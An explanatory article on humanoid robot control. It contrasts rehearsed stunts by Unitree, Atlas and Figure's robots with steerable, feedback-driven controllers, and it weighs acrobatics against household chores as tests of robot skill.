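On 16 February 2026, three weeks after Helix 02 appeared, the Chinese company Unitree put its robots on the Spring Festival Gala, China's most-watched television programme. More than a dozen humanoids waved swords, poles and nunchucks close to child performers, according to The Standard's *Chinas humanoid robots take centre stage for Lunar New Year showtime*. They also vaulted over tables, did repeated flips on one leg and used launchers to somersault at a height of more than 3 metres (CGTN, 2026). CGTN calls several of these moves world firsts, but it belongs to the same state media group as the gala's broadcaster.

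Unitree had planned the routine in detail, and its staff told CGTN that they had matched each move to the music and the human performers to within 0.1 seconds. According to *Unitree showcases 49 humanoid robots performing synchronized martial arts demo*, a Global Times report (Tao, 2026), a central station sent the robots their trajectories and movement sequences. Each robot combined proprioception with readings from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to work out where it was on the stage. If it strayed, it could return to formation on its own. A week after the gala, Unitree released a film of 49 robots performing at the Temple of Heaven in Beijing. Staff said that this routine was also pre-programmed and that nobody steered the robots, but that a robot could rebalance itself after a bad landing.

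Boston Dynamics' Atlas is the other robot people usually have in mind. Boston Dynamics' one-minute film *Walk, Run, Crawl, RL Fun*, from March 2025, shows policies the company trained by reinforcement learning, with human motion capture and animation as references. Popular Science's *Humanoid robots are breakdancing, with mixed results* found the walking and running easy, the frog-like crawl rather stiff, and the rolls and sweeping leg moves in need of work. The film's caption doesn't list what the robot sensed. By February 2026, Atlas could do a cartwheel followed by a backflip. Sebayang (2026), in *Boston Dynamics’ new Atlas humanoid robot pulls off backflip with cartwheel*, describes this as a last test of the research version's limits.

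For a football campaign later that year, the company taught Atlas a trick kick with crossed legs. In *Can Football Teach a Robot to Move*, Shu and Abe explain that they recorded a person doing the kick, retargeted the movement to Atlas and had the robot practise in simulation, where it gained a year's experience in 24 hours. System 0 was trained with the same method, motion tracking, but on a large collection of movements instead of one trick. The layer that keeps Helix 02 upright in a kitchen is therefore made the same way as the controllers behind many stunts.

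### Does a robot that replays a routine use feedback?

In its January announcement, Figure acknowledged that humanoid robots had jumped, danced and done yoga impressively, but wrote that nearly all of them "are not truly steerable". It said most replay motions planned offline, with limited feedback, and fail if an object shifts or contact differs from the plan. Figure named no systems and gave no count to support "most" or "nearly all".

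The part about offline planning fits Unitree's shows well. But following a planned movement is different from playing back a list of motor commands:

playback: command = planned pose at time t

tracking: command = policy (planned movement at time t, sensed state of the body at time t)

Playback would fail at the first slight push. A tracking policy compares the plan with what the body is doing and works out a new command at every step. Liao and colleagues trained controllers this way for cartwheels and spinning jumps on a real Unitree G1. Their policy uses the recorded joint angles mainly to tell how far into the movement it should be. It doesn't aim to match each one. Its output acts on each motor like the far end of a spring:

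torque ≈ stiffness × (commanded angle − actual angle)

If the robot tips forwards while its ankle is at the planned angle, it might need 10 newton-metres of torque to push itself back. With an illustrative stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, the policy would have to command an angle 0.25 radians (14 degrees) beyond the actual one. The robot departs from the planned joint angles to complete the planned movement. Each calculation takes less than a millisecond on the G1's own processor, so the robot can keep making these corrections throughout a cartwheel.

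"Limited feedback" is therefore wrong about the robot's own body, though more accurate about its surroundings. A controller that senses only joints and tilt can't detect that someone has moved a table, so it will vault where the table used to be. Unitree's robots had lidar, and CGTN writes that they adjusted their steps to the obstacles, but the broadcast didn't test this because the tables were presumably where the choreographers wanted them.

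A robot can carry out a planned movement despite unplanned contacts if its training was varied enough, so the claim that behaviour collapses when a contact changes is too sweeping. In *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi describe how Boston Dynamics' Atlas learned to squat, pick up a mini-fridge and carry it to an engineer. The reference motion was a simple animation planned offline. In simulation, the engineers varied the fridge's position and weight and the floor's grip, and pushed and pulled on both the robot and the fridge. They trained the policy for loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg), yet the real robot moved a fridge weighing more than 100 pounds (45 kg), with loose contents that shifted on the way. It adapted to the load through proprioception, without having to see it. Boston Dynamics reports that the move became very consistent but gives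 no success count.

### Controllers that people can steer

Later research partly supports Figure on steerability, a robot's ability to take on a new aim while it is moving. *OneSteer* (2026) describes the usual motion trackers as policies whose behaviour is fixed by a reference motion, so a robot following a recorded walk will hit a low bar if the person in the recording had no reason to duck.

However, the reference movement can be generated while the robot is moving. In *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking*, published in the same month as Helix 02, an operator steers a real robot with a game joystick. Software turns each command into a short stretch of movement and streams it to the tracker, which remains stable even where two stretches join abruptly. The same tracker also follows a person in a virtual-reality headset or a motion-capture suit through crawls, high kicks and deep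 squats. *HITCH* (2026) notes that a person, a planning program or a VLA can drive NVIDIA's SONIC.

Whether a robot is steerable thus depends largely on what supplies its targets. Helix 02 is steerable because System 1 keeps producing new targets from camera images. If engineers instead sent System 0 a fixed list of targets, it would presumably perform a fixed routine, much like the robots that Figure criticised.

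Figure's claim was more accurate for acrobatics than for walking. In August 2025, Liao and colleagues had shown joystick steering, navigation to a chosen point and obstacle avoidance on a real robot. They trained the steerable policy only on walking movements, and their cartwheels came from separate controllers that followed recordings. The steerable policy succeeded in 40 of 50 joystick runs and had difficulty switching between very different skills.

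A month after Figure's announcement, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) closed much of that gap in *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour*. An operator gives their G1 robot only a direction and a speed, and the robot uses a depth camera, which measures distance, to choose whether to step over an obstacle, vault it, climb it or roll off it. It vaulted at about 3 metres per second, climbed a 1.25 m wall (96% of its own height) and moved through a course for 60 seconds without stopping. It also adapted when people moved the obstacles during a run.

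To train it, the researchers joined a few short recordings of each skill to stretches of walking and running, with many different run-ups. They trained a separate tracker for each skill, then taught a single camera-driven policy to perform all the skills. The robot can choose between skills, but in training the height and depth of each obstacle stayed within 5 cm of the one in the recording, so it might fail on a very different obstacle. Depth images also show an object's shape but not its purpose, which is enough for getting over a box but not for deciding which cupboard the bowls belong in.

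*OneSteer* makes it possible to change a tracker's behaviour without retraining it. Its network drafts a plan for roughly the next second from the reference, the robot's state and some random numbers. A formula, called the cost, then measures how badly the plan violates a new requirement, such as how deeply the head would cut into a bar. The program changes the network's input in the direction that lowers the cost:

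new input = old input − step size × slope of the cost

The network makes an improved plan from the new input, and the whole process repeats 50 times a second without changing the weights. In simulated tests with 79 walking movements, steering raised the share of clean passages under a 1.25 m bar from 2% to 90%. A real G1, using its own lidar to find the bar, passed under one at 1.1 m in four of five attempts. The method clearly works on hardware, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to almost 100%.

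Figure described most stage shows of early 2026 fairly, but its description of humanoid research was less fair and has become less accurate as the research has changed.

### Which is harder?

A backflip demands a great deal of power in a very short time. Atlas weighs 90 kg. Raising its centre of mass by 0.4 m takes

energy = 90 × 9.81 × 0.4 ≈ 353 joules

If the push lasts a quarter of a second, the motors have to deliver about 1,400 watts on average. Lifting a 300 g glass by a metre in one second takes about 3 watts.

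A jump of that height keeps the robot in the air for 0.57 seconds, and it has to turn 360 degrees in that time. It can tuck in its legs to spin faster, but it has nothing to push against, so the landing depends mostly on the take-off. If it spins 5% too slowly, it lands 18 degrees short of upright and has a fraction of a second to regain its balance, whereas household chores rarely leave a robot so little room for error.

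Nearly everything about a robot's backflip is known in advance. The floor is flat, the robot's own body is the only one involved, and the move takes a second or two. A robot loading a dishwasher has to find each dish, work out how to hold it and fit it into a rack with about a centimetre to spare, then do something similar dozens of times. Even with perfect balance, it fails if it picks up the wrong bowl.

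Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any environment is much harder than doing one backflip on a stage. This ranking suits his company, which develops models for household robots, but it is hard to dispute because it compares an open-ended range of situations with one rehearsed event. The same distinction would apply to Helix 02, which had unloaded one dishwasher in one kitchen.

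Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, sees stunts as preparation for useful work. Wang told CGTN that an intelligent robot must first be able to move well, and that a robot stable enough for martial arts should be safer and more reliable elsewhere. Rodriguez and colleagues argue more narrowly that handstands and backflips teach Atlas to use its full range of motion and to recover from slips and falls. This is plausible, since good vision alone won't keep a robot from falling while it carries plates.

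But a robot can fail at chores even when its controller is excellent at movement, as SONIC's mixed results with the pedal bin showed. Most of what was missing had to do with sight, timing and contact, which more acrobatics wouldn't improve. UTS (2026), a commentary on the gala from the University of Technology Sydney, similarly distinguishes shows a company can rehearse from complex settings that demand reliability, safety and reasonable cost.

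Likewise, a robot's ability to do household chores doesn't show that it can do acrobatics. Nothing in the kitchen film requires the robot to leave the ground, and Figure 03's top speed is well under half that of the vaulting G1.

Chores are also an incomplete test of physical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues criticise the leading learned systems for relying too much on cameras, making contact mostly with their fingertips and handling almost nothing heavy. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Helix 02, because the robot also uses its hip and foot. The rest applies fairly well, since Figure has described touch sensors only in the fingertips and showed the robot carrying plastic dishes.

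Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics told Ars Technica that viewers see a humanoid dance and assume it can do whatever a human dancer could, and that some start-ups take advantage of this to raise money. Viewers can make the same mistake with housework. A person who can empty a dishwasher can almost certainly wipe a table or cook an egg, but a robot that has learned to empty a dishwasher from recordings may be unable to do either.

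### Figure's own stunt

Eight months after distancing itself from jumping robots, Figure released a film in which its old Figure 02 robots jump into molten steel. In its announcement of 30 September 2026, Figure wrote that it destroyed the robots to keep others from getting its custom hardware, and that taking them apart would have delayed its next model. The idea came from Arnold Schwarzenegger, whose character in Terminator 2 is destroyed in the same way.

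The training began on the company's campus in San Jose, where robots jumped from the second floor of a building onto large airbags. Engineers then shipped the robots to a foundry in Imatra, Finland, with a new model trained in simulation on stunt artists' movements. The team had 24 hours and six melts of steel at the foundry, with 20 minutes in each melt before a crust formed.

*Horde of Obsolete Humanoid Robots Made to Hurl Themselves* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the film as a company promotion in which robots jumped from a catwalk. The film looked unlikely enough that a San Diego television station examined it in a fact-checking feature, *Fact or Fiction* (Rozzen, 2026). Figure states that the jump was real and that the robots performed it autonomously.

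A robot that jumps off a ledge has very little control over where it lands. If it leaves horizontally,

distance = speed × √(2 × height / g)

If the robot took off from a height of 4 m at a horizontal speed of 1.5 metres per second, it would land about 1.35 m out, and taking off 10% too fast would add 14 cm. These are example numbers, because Figure has published neither the height nor the speed. The robot needed an accurate take-off, but it did not have to handle objects or, as a gymnast does, withstand a landing.

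The stunt shows that the training method reveals little about a robot's purpose. Rewarding a simulated robot for matching human movement can produce a balance controller for a kitchen or a single leap into a furnace. Figure doesn't say whether the new model was based on System 0, whether the robots aimed with their cameras, or whether anyone could have redirected them once they had started. From what Figure has disclosed, the jump could easily be the kind of preplanned performance that the company criticised in January.

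### The show home as a stage

A kitchen demonstration can also be staged. Even without a hidden operator, a company can make the task easier by lighting the room evenly, clearing the worktops, choosing dishes that are easy to hold and putting them where the robot has often found them before. If the robot has also practised in that room, the demonstration is somewhat like a rehearsed routine, although the robot still has to see and grasp each dish. According to GeekPark, one of the biggest complaints about Helix before version 2.5 was that every demonstration took place in a well-lit show home.

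Like Figure's robots, Atlas depends on practice in a particular setting. Shu and Abe write that it will need new training every time it moves into a new environment, and they compare this to a new employee learning the job.

Figure responded with the trial in 30 rented homes. This addresses the most serious part of the complaint, because a robot can't rely on a memorised layout in a home it has never entered. GeekPark's reporter called the trial a real advance, even though the rented homes still looked like show homes.
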